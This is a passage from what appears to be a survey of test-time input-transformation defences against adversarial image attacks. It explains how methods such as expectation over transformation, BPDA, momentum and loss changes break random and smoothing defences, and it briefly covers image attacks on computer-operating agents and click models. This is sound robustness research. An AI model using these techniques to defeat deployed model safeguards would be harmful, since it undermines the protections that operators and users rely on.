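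Dziedzic and Krishnan then applied five transforms at test time only: Gaussian noise, uniform noise, colour-depth reduction and two forms of compression. One form removes the image's highest frequencies, and the other uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to keep only its dominant patterns. They gradually strengthened each transform and plotted accuracy against distortion, the ℓ2 distance between the transform's input and output. The five curves were very similar and peaked at about the same distortion. Peak accuracy was about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, compared with 93.6% and 76.1% on clean images. They concluded that the size of a disturbance matters more than its kind.

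Noise changes the network's score through thousands of small contributions, one for each input value. If the contributions are independent and the network is roughly linear over the range of the noise, their sum is close to a normal distribution, whose spread depends on the variance of the noise but not on the shape of its distribution. The same reasoning applies to jitter, which Dziedzic and Krishnan did not test.

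The rule has exceptions. Xu and colleagues found that colour-depth reduction and median filtering gave very different results against the ℓ0 attack. Xie and colleagues randomly shifted the brightness of the whole image by up to 32 levels out of 255, a large distortion by ℓ2 distance, but accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack recovered only to 34.5%. Their networks had trained with the same random brightness changes and had presumably learned to make the same prediction regardless of them, even on adversarial examples.

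Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019), in *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, also found differences between smoothing filters. They tuned seven filters against PGD on ImageNet and kept four, including a plain mean filter. They dropped the other three, including Gaussian blur and the median filter, because accuracy was 20–30% lower. Gaussian blur and a mean filter do nearly the same thing, so some of this gap probably comes from the tuning.

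### Why minimal adversarial examples are unstable

Dziedzic and Krishnan explain the recoveries by how sharply the model's output changes around an adversarial example. Let f(x) be the model's confidence in one class, and let η be the disturbance that the defender adds. For small η, a Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x+\eta) \approx f(x) + \eta\cdot\nabla f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^{\top} H(x)\,\eta$$

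The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how the gradient ∇f, or slope, changes from place to place. The first two terms after f(x) add at most ‖η‖M₁ + ½‖η‖²M₂. Here M₁ is the length of the gradient, and M₂ is the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. If M₁ and M₂ are large, a small disturbance can change the prediction.

Dziedzic and Krishnan computed the gradient of the loss for every class on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On 99% of clean images, the correct class had the smallest gradient, so the prediction was in a flat region. On adversarial examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack, the wrongly predicted class had the smallest gradient only 1% of the time. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian were also about ten times higher on average for adversarial images than for the originals. Adding Gaussian noise to the adversarial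 images increased the gradient for the wrong class and reduced it for the correct class, and the model soon predicted the correct label again.

These transforms may seem to work because of how the attack searches. An attack that minimises the perturbation doesn't need to change the input further once the label changes, so the input ends up just across the decision boundary.

But being close to the boundary does not fully explain a recovery rate of 85%. If the boundary is flat, as it is for a linear classifier, Gaussian noise corrects an adversarial example less than half the time. The probability is 1 − Φ(d/σ), where d is the example's distance beyond the boundary, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A higher rate requires a curved boundary. For example, if the region with the wrong label is a narrow pocket, most random directions lead out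 of it. In the Taylor expansion, the slope term averages to zero over many noise draws, leaving ½σ² times the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

The Hessian result is therefore the more important part of the explanation, but it is incomplete because Dziedzic and Krishnan report the largest curvature, not the sum. Their experiment with repeated noise supports the idea of a pocket. They added fresh uniform noise to many copies of each adversarial image, classified the copies, and took the most common answer. With 128 copies and the best noise level, accuracy was within three points of clean accuracy, so the correct label is the most common one around most of these adversarial examples.

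Not all adversarial examples are unstable. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, against PGD attacks that maximise the loss. Under small noise (1/255 or 4/255), CLIP's internal representation moved less for adversarial images than for clean ones, which the paper calls "false stability". Only larger noise made the adversarial images unstable. This is consistent with the weaker recoveries that Xu and colleagues found under FGSM and BIM.

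### The recovery window

An attacker can exploit this without knowing which transform the defender uses, by making the perturbation somewhat larger than necessary. Dziedzic and Krishnan showed this by attacking an ImageNet photograph at several strengths, adding increasing amounts of Gaussian noise, and classifying 100 noisy copies at each noise level. With a weak attack, the most common answer changed from the wrong class to the correct one as the noise increased, then to an unrelated class once the noise hid the picture. They call the noise levels that give the correct class the recovery window. Stronger attacks narrowed this window and then closed it, while the perturbation remained invisible to a person. They found a similar window on a time series dataset of foetal heart recordings, where a disturbance worked only if its ℓ2 size was between 0.7 and 1.6.

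The flat-boundary formula suggests that an attacker needs little extra distortion to withstand the noise. If σ is 0.03 and the attacker goes 0.06 beyond the boundary, noise brings the image back across it only 2% of the time. The ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner perturbations in the CIFAR-10 tests by Xu and colleagues were about 0.29 long, so the extra distance would lengthen them by about a fifth. With a curved boundary, the attacker has to go further.

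Tang and colleagues studied both the smoothing and the attack, using 39,156 ImageNet images that their network classified correctly before the attack. They first varied the smoothing against a fixed 20-step PGD attack. Accuracy rose with stronger smoothing and then fell, as expected from the recovery window. With anisotropic diffusion, a filter that smooths an image while preserving its edges, the best accuracy was 72.2% at a perturbation budget of 0.01 and 55.5% at 0.05.

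They then held the smoothing fixed and increased the number of PGD steps from 1 to 100 within the same budget. Without a defence, accuracy fell and then levelled off, but with smoothing it fell and then rose again. This is probably because iterative attacks overfit to the network they target, which is how Xie and colleagues explain their own results. If so, extra steps make the perturbation more specific to the unsmoothed network and easier for a filter to disrupt. Running PGD for longer is therefore not necessarily a harder test of a transform if the attack ignores it.

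The best strength also varies from image to image. When Tang and colleagues chose the best number of smoothing steps for each image, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 83.6% at the smaller budget and from 55.5% to 70.1% at the larger one. This is an upper limit, because the choice requires knowing the correct label. They also showed that the choice of test images can easily favour one filter. Anisotropic diffusion scored 100% and a mean filter 93.8% on one subset of more than 10,000 images, but on another subset the mean filter scored 100% and anisotropic diffusion 93.6%. Results from a hundred images, like those of Xu and colleagues, therefore deserve some caution.

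Newer attacks on AI agents show the same pattern. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) describes an image attack on agents that operate a computer. In one test, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time without a defence. Gaussian noise reduced this to 83.5% at σ = 2/255, 50.7% at 4/255 and 20.6% at 8/255. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that decide where to click on a screenshot. On one model, a light blur or JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate from 75% to below 21% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.2% to about 80%. The paper notes that this does not establish robustness to an attack optimised through the blur or the compression.

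### Guessing the wrong defence

Dziedzic and Krishnan also tested an attacker who knows that the defender disturbs the input but has to guess which transform it uses. The attacker picks a transform, designs a Carlini–Wagner attack to survive it, and uses the result whatever the actual defence is. They limited the attacker to one adaptive step. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the attacker's guess in the rows and the defence in use in the columns.

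| Attacker's guess | Frequency compression | Colour depth | SVD compression | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.3% | 93.0% | 93.1% | 92.5% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Frequency compression | 0.2% | 80.8% | 83.1% | 81.2% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Colour depth | 3.9% | 0.7% | 43.6% | 47.3% | 60.5% | 62.4% |
| SVD compression | 2.0% | 48.0% | 0.8% | 46.5% | 62.9% | 65.8% |
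| Gaussian noise | 4.5% | 48.7% | 44.8% | 51.5% | 61.8% | 60.2% |
| Uniform noise | 3.5% | 30.3% | 30.6% | 30.2% | 48.1% | 51.6% |
| Laplace noise | 3.1% | 23.4% | 24.6% | 23.8% | 39.2% | 46.7% |

Without an attack, every defence keeps accuracy above 91%, and uniform and Laplace noise reduce it the most. Laplace noise resembles Gaussian noise but produces large values more often.

An attacker who guesses frequency compression defeats that defence completely but does little damage to the others. One who guesses colour-depth reduction or SVD compression defeats the matching defence almost completely and lowers accuracy to between 44% and 66% with every other defence except frequency compression, which fails whatever the attacker guesses.

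Against a defender who uses Gaussian noise, an attacker does more damage by guessing the wrong type of noise. Accuracy is 51.5% when the attacker correctly guesses Gaussian noise, 30.2% when they guess uniform noise, and 23.8% when they guess Laplace noise. Dziedzic and Krishnan attribute the advantage of the uniform guess over the Gaussian one to the higher noise level they used for it. An attack that has to survive stronger noise presumably ends further beyond the decision boundary, so the wrong guess would work for the same reason as a deliberately larger perturbation. The table doesn't give the perturbation sizes needed to confirm this.

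They slightly overstate the result in their text, which puts the accuracy of randomised defences against the Laplace guess at about 23.8% at most. Their table has 39.2% for uniform noise and 46.7% for Laplace noise. In a test on 100 images, they showed that an attacker with more adaptive steps can drive accuracy to zero. On ImageNet, the Laplace guess was again the most damaging overall, but noise defences held up better, with 29.8% accuracy for Gaussian noise and 50.0% for Laplace noise.

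Other work also suggests that attackers benefit from preparing for noise. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) made adversarial examples that were robust to Gaussian noise, and found that they also survived rotation, blur and JPEG compression better than ordinary ones. Preparing for random cropping helped less against other transforms. *VALD* (2026) tested a defence for models that take both images and text against an attack built with random cropping. The defence scored 0.359 with cropping, but 0.687 with pixel masking and 0.707 with blur, close to its score of about 0.72 on clean images.

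### Noise at training time and at test time

All the transforms in the table act on a network that was not trained with them. To test how much this matters, Dziedzic and Krishnan added Gaussian noise to a network's weights, either only at test time or in both training and testing. Noise with σ of 0.01 hardly changed clean accuracy but did not make the network more robust. Noise with σ of 0.02 made the network's answers random when added only at test time, but training with the same noise restored its clean accuracy. A network trained with σ of 0.07 was more robust, though its clean accuracy was lower. Training with noise therefore allowed the network to tolerate enough of it to affect an attack.

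A design called RobustNet adds noise before each convolutional layer (a layer that scans an image for local patterns) and trains with that noise. With σ of 0.2 at the input and 0.1 at the inner layers, it was more robust than networks with noise only at the inner layers or only at the input, even with input noise at σ of 0.3. Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise again gave the same robustness.

The attackers in these comparisons knew about the noise, and such attackers do much more damage when the model was not trained with the transform. At a perturbation length of 0.4, frequency compression kept up to 50% accuracy against an unaware attacker and 0% against one that accounted for it. RobustNet lost about 10 points when PGD averaged its gradients over ten noise draws, and further draws made little difference. Dziedzic and Krishnan infer that part of RobustNet's measured robustness comes from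 randomised gradients. Combining RobustNet with adversarial training gave better results than adversarial training alone on two image datasets, and also did best on the heart recordings.

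## What happens when a white-box attacker takes the transform into account?

An adaptive white-box attacker treats the transform as one more layer at the front of the network and looks for a perturbation that still works after passing through it. Few defences built from random or filtering transforms have kept much of their robustness under such attacks.

### Gradients that lead the attack astray

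PGD works only if the gradient points towards higher loss. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design deprives the attacker of such a gradient, and they distinguish three causes:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a step such as rounding or because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients change with every random draw, so a gradient computed from one draw can be wrong for the next.
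- Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds its output back in many times, for example in a loop that gradually cleans an image. The attacker has to multiply many derivatives together, and the product shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

In all three cases adversarial examples may be as common as before, but PGD doesn't find them. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

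1. A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
2. A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
3. An attack with an unlimited budget does not succeed every time.
4. Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
5. A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

If a white-box attack is working, an unlimited budget should bring accuracy to zero, because the attacker can swap the image for any other. Yet in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a version of PGD with momentum left one network with 16% accuracy even when it could change every pixel across the full brightness range.

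Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues re-examined, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples made for another model. An attack with full access to the model should do more damage than one without it, so this result suggested that the white-box attack was weak. A better white-box attack then cut accuracy to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

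A defence that shows none of these signs may still be obfuscating gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied a defence that had passed all five checks, which adds Gaussian noise inside the network. They trained networks adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, the plain network was 50.9% accurate and the one with noise in its weights 60.6%. When the attacker averaged each gradient over 25 noise draws, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had left it less robust than the plain one.

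### Averaging over the random draws

An attacker who can't predict the defender's random draw can still look for a perturbation that works on average. The quantity to raise is then the expected loss over all versions t of the transform:

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L(f(t(x)), y)\right]$$

Suppose there are N possible versions, and version tᵢ has probability pᵢ. The expected loss is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

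$$\nabla J(x) = \nabla \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\, L(f(t_i(x)), y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\, \nabla L(f(t_i(x)), y) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\nabla L(f(t(x)), y)\right]$$

The gradient of the average loss over a transform's random versions is the average of the gradients for each version. Under mild conditions, this also holds for continuous noise, which has infinitely many versions. Expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates the average gradient by sampling. At each PGD step, the attacker draws k versions of the transform, computes the gradient through each, averages them, and then steps and projects as usual. The draws do not depend on the input, so the attacker can treat them as constants when differentiating.

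PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the number of draws an attacker needs depends on how often the averaged gradient has the correct sign. Suppose an entry is roughly normally distributed across draws, with a standard deviation four times its mean. A single draw gives the correct sign 60% of the time. Averaging ten draws raises this to 79%, and averaging 30 to 91%. Even a sign that is right only 60% of the time moves the input in the right direction on average, so an attack with many steps may not need EOT at all.

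EOT with k draws requires k times as many gradient computations per step. Athalye and colleagues do not count this extra computation as robustness, arguing that a defence is no harder to break if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

### A stand-in for steps with no useful slope

Averaging does not help when every gradient is zero. By the chain rule, the gradient through a transform t is

$$\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y) = J_t(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z = t(x)}$$

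where J_t(x) is the matrix of slopes of the transform's outputs with respect to its inputs. Consider rounding to 16 evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1. A pixel of 0.520 becomes 0.533, and so does a pixel of 0.521. The slope is zero, which makes the whole product zero.

Over longer distances, though, rounding follows its input closely. As the pixel rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the rounded value also rises from 0.4 to 0.6, an average slope of 1. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses this. In its simplest form, for transforms where t(x) is close to x, it works as follows:

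1. Apply the real transform to get z = t(x), and run the network on z.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z.
3. Use that gradient as if it were the gradient with respect to x, which amounts to replacing J_t(x) with the identity matrix.
4. Step, project and repeat.

For transforms that change the input more, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which means computing gradients through a smooth function that resembles t while keeping t itself in the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function in both passes made the attack much weaker, and useless against one defence. BPDA tends to need more steps because its gradients are approximate.

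### What each transform demands of the attacker

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the transformed input, and K for the smoothing matrix.

| Transform | Gradient with respect to the original input | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel smoothing | Kᵀg, exact | ordinary PGD |
| Gaussian noise and jitter | g, exact for each draw | EOT at most |
| Random masking | g, with zeros where the mask blanked the input | EOT at most |
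| Random cropping, resizing and padding | exact for each draw | EOT at most |
| Colour-depth reduction and JPEG compression | zero or missing | BPDA |
| Total variation minimisation and image quilting | missing, and different for each draw | BPDA with EOT |

Kernel smoothing, noise, jitter and masking are therefore among the easier cases for an attacker. The attacker doesn't need BPDA for any of them, and for smoothing only has to include the filter in the PGD computation. Masking hides some gradient entries on each draw, but if the defender masks half of the values at random, the chance that a given value is masked in all of ten draws is about one in a thousand.

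Removing part of a perturbation may also restore less accuracy than expected. In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2020) removed parts of known perturbations while leaving the ImageNet photographs intact, which no real mask can do. Their ResNet-152 had a clean accuracy of 79%. For FGSM perturbations with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, removing a random half made almost no difference, and removing 80% raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%. Removing the perturbation patch by patch did not help either. At a budget of 1, accuracy recovered further but stayed nearly 30 points below clean accuracy.

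They also split PGD perturbations by frequency. Removing only the high frequencies, as an ideal smoothing filter would, improved accuracy little. Accuracy reached 70–72% only when they removed both high and low frequencies. The attacks in these tests were not designed to counter the defence, so an attacker who prepares for masking or smoothing starts with an advantage.

### The 2018 re-examination

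Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients and partially broke the seventh, in each case under the threat model that the defence's designers had chosen.

EOT was enough to defeat Guo and colleagues' random cropping and rescaling, and BPDA with the identity was enough to defeat their colour-depth reduction and JPEG compression. Defeating their total variation minimisation and quilting required both. On ImageNet, accuracy with the strongest of these defences fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget Guo and colleagues had considered, and every attack produced the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

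With Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding, accuracy under EOT also fell to 0%, at a budget of 8/255. The strongest attack in Xie and colleagues' own tests optimised against a small fixed set of patterns and left 32.8% of initially correct images correct. Athalye and colleagues explain that this attack overfitted to those patterns. EOT draws new patterns at every step, so the perturbation can't overfit to a fixed set. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the defended network was wrong ten times out of ten, which rules out lucky draws as the cause of the 0% result.

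Stochastic activation pruning, a third randomised defence among the nine, is closely related to random masking. It sets randomly chosen neurons to zero inside each layer of the network, and its designers had tested it only against one-step attacks. An attack that averaged gradients over ten random draws at each step reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

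### Plain PGD is often enough

These results made EOT look essential for attacking random defences. To test this, Gao and colleagues took the published attack code for five defences, turned EOT off by setting the number of draws per step to one, and adjusted only the number of steps and the step size. The five were the three random defences above, k-winners-take-all (which keeps only the largest activations in each layer), and a statistical test for detecting adversarial examples.

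| Defence | Gradient computations with EOT | Success with EOT | Gradient computations without EOT | Success without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' transforms | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detector | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

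Gao and colleagues conclude that ordinary PGD works if it takes more and smaller steps. Against random resizing and activation pruning, it worked even with the published step size and no more steps than the original attacks. An attack on random resizing succeeded on every image with 200 gradient computations, so it encountered at most 200 of the 12,528 patterns, under 2%. It therefore didn't need to optimise against all of them, which Xie and colleagues had claimed nobody could do.

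This is because PGD already averages over random draws across its steps. Each step uses a new draw, and if the steps are small, the input hardly moves between draws. A hundred small steps with one draw each then have much the same effect as a few large steps with many draws each. A random rotation of up to 90 degrees either way gave the same result. With 50 gradient computations, 50 steps with one draw each and ten steps with five draws each both succeeded on all of the ImageNet images.

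EOT does help when the randomness is strong enough. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks that were trained with Gaussian noise and predicted by majority vote over 500 noisy copies of the input. The attacker had a perturbation budget of 8/255 and had to make the network predict a chosen wrong label. At σ = 0.25, plain PGD did well if it ran for more steps. At σ = 0.5, EOT with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded 40.3% of the time, while plain PGD with 1,000 steps succeeded 34.8% of the time. Both attacks used 1,000 gradient computations, so the 5.5-point difference came from how those computations were divided between steps and draws.

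Noise with σ = 0.5 is extreme. Its standard deviation is half of the full brightness range and about 16 times the attacker's budget. In Han's time series experiments the corresponding ratio was 3 for Gaussian noise and 5 for jitter. The comparison is rough, since the data and networks differ, but it suggests that plain PGD with enough small steps would already be a fair test of Han's random transforms. (The noise level is not the only factor, because the same noise protects a network less once the network has learned to ignore it.)

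### Many transforms at once

If one random transform is too predictable, a defender can combine many. The best-known attempt is the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues proposed in 2019. BaRT picks several transforms at random from a large pool that includes noise, blur, colour changes, cropping and JPEG compression, then applies them in random order, each at a random strength. Raff and colleagues reported robust accuracy on ImageNet 24 times that of earlier defences. BaRT withstood attack for about three years.

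*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) traced much of that success to a weak attack. Raff and colleagues had used BPDA with a small neural network trained to imitate each transform. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and compared ways of computing the gradient. All the attacks used 40 steps, EOT and a budget of 16/255.

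| How the attacker computes gradients | Full BaRT | BaRT with only differentiable transforms |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Learned imitations (BPDA) | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, imitations elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact | – | 26.1% |

Attacks that used the learned imitations did worse than attacks that ignored the transforms. One reason is that each output pixel of the imitating network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network can't reproduce a crop that shifts a 224-pixel image much farther than that. The imitations were also trained on unmodified images, whereas in BaRT each transform receives the output of the ones before it. The attacker then multiplies the gradients of several transforms together, so one bad imitation can make the whole product inaccurate.

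Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest version of the defence they could. They used only transforms with usable gradients, including smooth versions of some that lacked them, and ran an automated search for transform strengths and probabilities that gave high robust accuracy. The defended network averages its predicted probabilities over many transformed copies of the input.

| Attack on the tuned defence | Imagenette (16/255) | CIFAR-10 (8/255) |
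|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| PGD with EOT (baseline) | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

Since the baseline had exact gradients and averaged them correctly, the fall from 70.8% to 6.3% must have another cause. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute it to variance. In the simple case of a smooth, convex problem, the error of a gradient method after T steps is of the order

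$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{s}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where s measures how much the gradient estimates vary between draws. The second term shrinks slowly, and halving it takes either four times as many steps or half the variation. A neural network is not convex, but the attacks with lower variance did turn out to be the stronger ones. Three changes made the difference.

The first was the loss. The baseline computes a cross-entropy loss for each transformed copy and averages the losses. Sitawarin and colleagues instead average the network's raw scores (logits) over the copies and then raise the gap between the best wrong class and the correct one:

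$$\max_{j \ne y} F_j - F_y, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_t\left[f(t(x))\right]$$

With cross-entropy, a transformed copy that the network classifies correctly with high confidence contributes almost no gradient, even though the attacker most needs to change such copies. A loss based on the gap between raw scores does not lose its gradient in this way.

The second change, the skip gradient method, comes from research on transfer attacks. Each random draw in effect creates a different network with the same weights, so the perturbation has to transfer from the draws used in the attack to those used at test time. The method halves the gradient through a ResNet's processing blocks, which gives more weight to the connections that bypass them. Of four transfer techniques, it was the only one that improved the attack in every setting.

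Finally, they added momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into later steps and so averages out some of the randomness. Their optimiser, AggMo, combines several momentum terms with different memory lengths, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a single length. On Imagenette, AggMo alone cut accuracy to 23%, the other two changes without momentum cut it to 51%, and all three together cut it to 6.3%.

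On CIFAR-10, the better attack lowered accuracy by only another four points, to 29.9%. Some of the remaining accuracy may be real robustness that the network gained by training on transformed images, or the attack may still be too weak. Either way, two adversarially trained networks with about the same clean accuracy (81–82%) did better, scoring 45–47% under attack. Adversarial training of the randomised network raised its robust accuracy to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 but only to 8.7% on Imagenette. Training used 50 attack steps, but on Imagenette the attack needs more than 1,000 before its effect levels off.

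AutoAttack did poorly partly because most of its component attacks stop at the first misclassification. With a randomised defence, that error may be due to chance, and the network may classify the same image correctly next time.

### Noisy copies at several resolutions

"Ensemble everything everywhere" (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combines random changes to the input with a vote among the network's layers. The defence copies an image at several resolutions, adds noise before and after resizing each copy, and applies random jitter, contrast and colour changes. The network processes the copies as one stack and makes a prediction from each of several layers. To combine these predictions, a rule called CrossMax discounts any layer or class with unusually high scores, then takes the third-highest remaining score for each class.

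The defence had more advantages than most. It kept high clean accuracy and needed no adversarial training. When an attacker started from a blank image and altered it to make the model classify it as "cat", recognisable cat features appeared. This is typical of robust models and suggested that the gradients were informative.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the gradients used in the original attack were not informative enough. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, which disappeared when they fixed the random draws and partly smoothed out when they averaged over many draws. They also retrained the network's last layer so that every input was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack should have found all of these examples but found only 60%. The table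 shows how accuracy on 100 test images fell as they improved the attack, using a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more draws, a different loss and other adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |

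Replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the attack caused the largest single drop on CIFAR-10, 21 points. EOT alone contributed a drop of only about five points, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that long runs of plain PGD already overcome much of the randomness. The attack in the last row used up to 100 draws per step, and more draws brought no consistent improvement.

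An earlier version of this re-evaluation, by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, overstated the damage. Their attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the perturbation budget from the previous stage's output, so the total perturbation could reach ten times the permitted size. Fort found the mistake, and the corrected attack stays within the budget. Zhang and colleagues now save the adversarial images to disk and check them with a separate program. Attack code needs as much scrutiny as a defence because a bug in either can produce a striking result.

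### Filters trained to disagree

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) tested older transforms on four ImageNet networks as a baseline for its own defence. These included JPEG compression at quality 50 and BaRT with five transforms. The adaptive attack used 40 PGD steps with BPDA and five random draws per step, at a budget of 4/255.

| Network | JPEG: clean | JPEG: unaware PGD | JPEG: adaptive PGD | BaRT: clean | BaRT: unaware PGD | BaRT: adaptive PGD |
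|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 45.0% | 41.3% | 0% | 50.8% | 23.3% | 6.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 76.7% | 37.6% | 0% | 61.4% | 27.5% | 11.2% |
| DeiT-S | 81.0% | 19.1% | 0% | 74.1% | 28.6% | 5.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.1% | 35.5% | 0% | 68.8% | 31.2% | 7.3% |

The last two networks are vision transformers, so the newer architecture does not rescue the old transforms.

DRIFT puts four small learned filters in front of a frozen network and picks one at random on each pass. Han's theorem relies on gradients from different draws pointing in different directions, and DRIFT trains its filters to produce such gradients. Guesmi and Shafique show that a perturbation computed through one filter should then transfer poorly to the others. They report 53.8% accuracy for ResNet-v2 and 56.7% for ViT-B/16 under PGD with EOT.

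But a white-box attacker can average the gradients through several filters instead of relying on one. Suppose the gradients through the four filters have equal length and are at right angles to one another. A step along their average then raises the loss through every filter half as fast as a step aimed at that filter alone, so the attack is slower but still works. In Guesmi and Shafique's own results, accuracy fell as the attacker used more draws per step. At 4/255, ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 57.6% with five draws to 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with 20. At 8/255, it fell from 37.5% to 24.8% and then 18.5%. The headline results use five draws, so they overstate the robustness. If the choice of filter is the only random element, an attacker could also compute the exact average from one gradient through each of the four filters, without sampling.

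Guesmi and Shafique checked for obfuscated gradients and found a smooth loss surface. But their plot only covers moves of up to 0.017 in ℓ2 length, and an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 can move a 224 × 224 colour image by about 6. PGD could still fail to find adversarial examples at that larger scale because of misleading gradients.

A smooth, fully differentiable front end can hide gradients. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a convolutional network in front of a frozen classifier, with a connection that carries the image around the network unchanged, much as in DRIFT's filters. They trained only the front end, on adversarial examples, for at most one epoch with a tiny learning rate. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with this front end kept 88% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks. When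 they used BPDA to compute gradients as if the front end were absent, accuracy fell to 0%.

The same bypass does less damage to DRIFT, whose accuracy is higher under BPDA with EOT (60.2% for ResNet-v2) than under EOT alone. This is limited evidence of robustness, because DRIFT's filters are trained on adversarial examples computed on the network without them, which are exactly what a bypass produces. The filters have exact gradients, and replacing these with an approximation only weakened the attack, so accuracy under EOT alone is the relevant figure.

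### Vision-language models

Most tests of transforms on vision-language models such as CLIP use a weaker attacker than "white-box" suggests. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) runs PGD against undefended CLIP, then applies the defences to the resulting adversarial images. The paper calls this the standard white-box setting for test-time defences on these models because CLIP's weights are public, while an attacker may not know which defence a particular user has added.

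*FPT-Noise* (2025) makes the same assumption. It adds noise tailored to each image, which raised average robust accuracy by 52.4 points against ten-step PGD at a budget of 1/255. An ensemble of ordinary image transforms gained little. These results are comparable to the recoveries Xie and colleagues and Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 against attackers who ignored their transforms. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) found that existing defences of this kind degrade sharply as attacks become stronger, even without an adaptive attacker. It proposes averaging CLIP's features over noisy copies of each image, with the noise level chosen per image.

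One exception is *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026), which includes an attack with both BPDA and EOT. Its defence, DBD, combines random cropping, resizing and flipping with Gaussian noise and other transforms. Used alone, noise sometimes defended well but substantially lowered clean accuracy, while the cropping and flipping slightly improved it. The adaptive test used Caltech101, a set of object photographs, with ten PGD steps at 1/255 against one CLIP model and 100 steps at 4/255 against another. The paper reports that DBD stayed robust, scoring 94.24% in a version of the test that used pseudo-labels instead of true ones. That is much better than any random transform has done on image classifiers, but the result comes from one dataset, and the defence's own designers ran the test. BaRT and the multi-resolution defence also did well in their designers' tests, but both lost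 more than half of their robust accuracy when other researchers built stronger attacks.

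## Do the transforms stop transferred attacks and query attacks?

A transfer attacker finishes the perturbation before the transform is applied, so they have to account for the transform in advance. A query attacker instead learns from the model's outputs on transformed inputs, and a random transform makes those outputs noisy.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

Networks trained for the same task learn to use many of the same features, so the input changes that raise their losses are partly the same. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is c + u and the target's is c + v, where c is the shared part and u and v are specific to each network. A small step along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If c has length 1, u and v have length 2, and all three are at right angles to each other, the cosine is 1/(√5 × √5)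 = 0.2. The step is a fifth as effective as one of the same length along the target's own gradient, because most of it is along u, which doesn't affect the target's loss.

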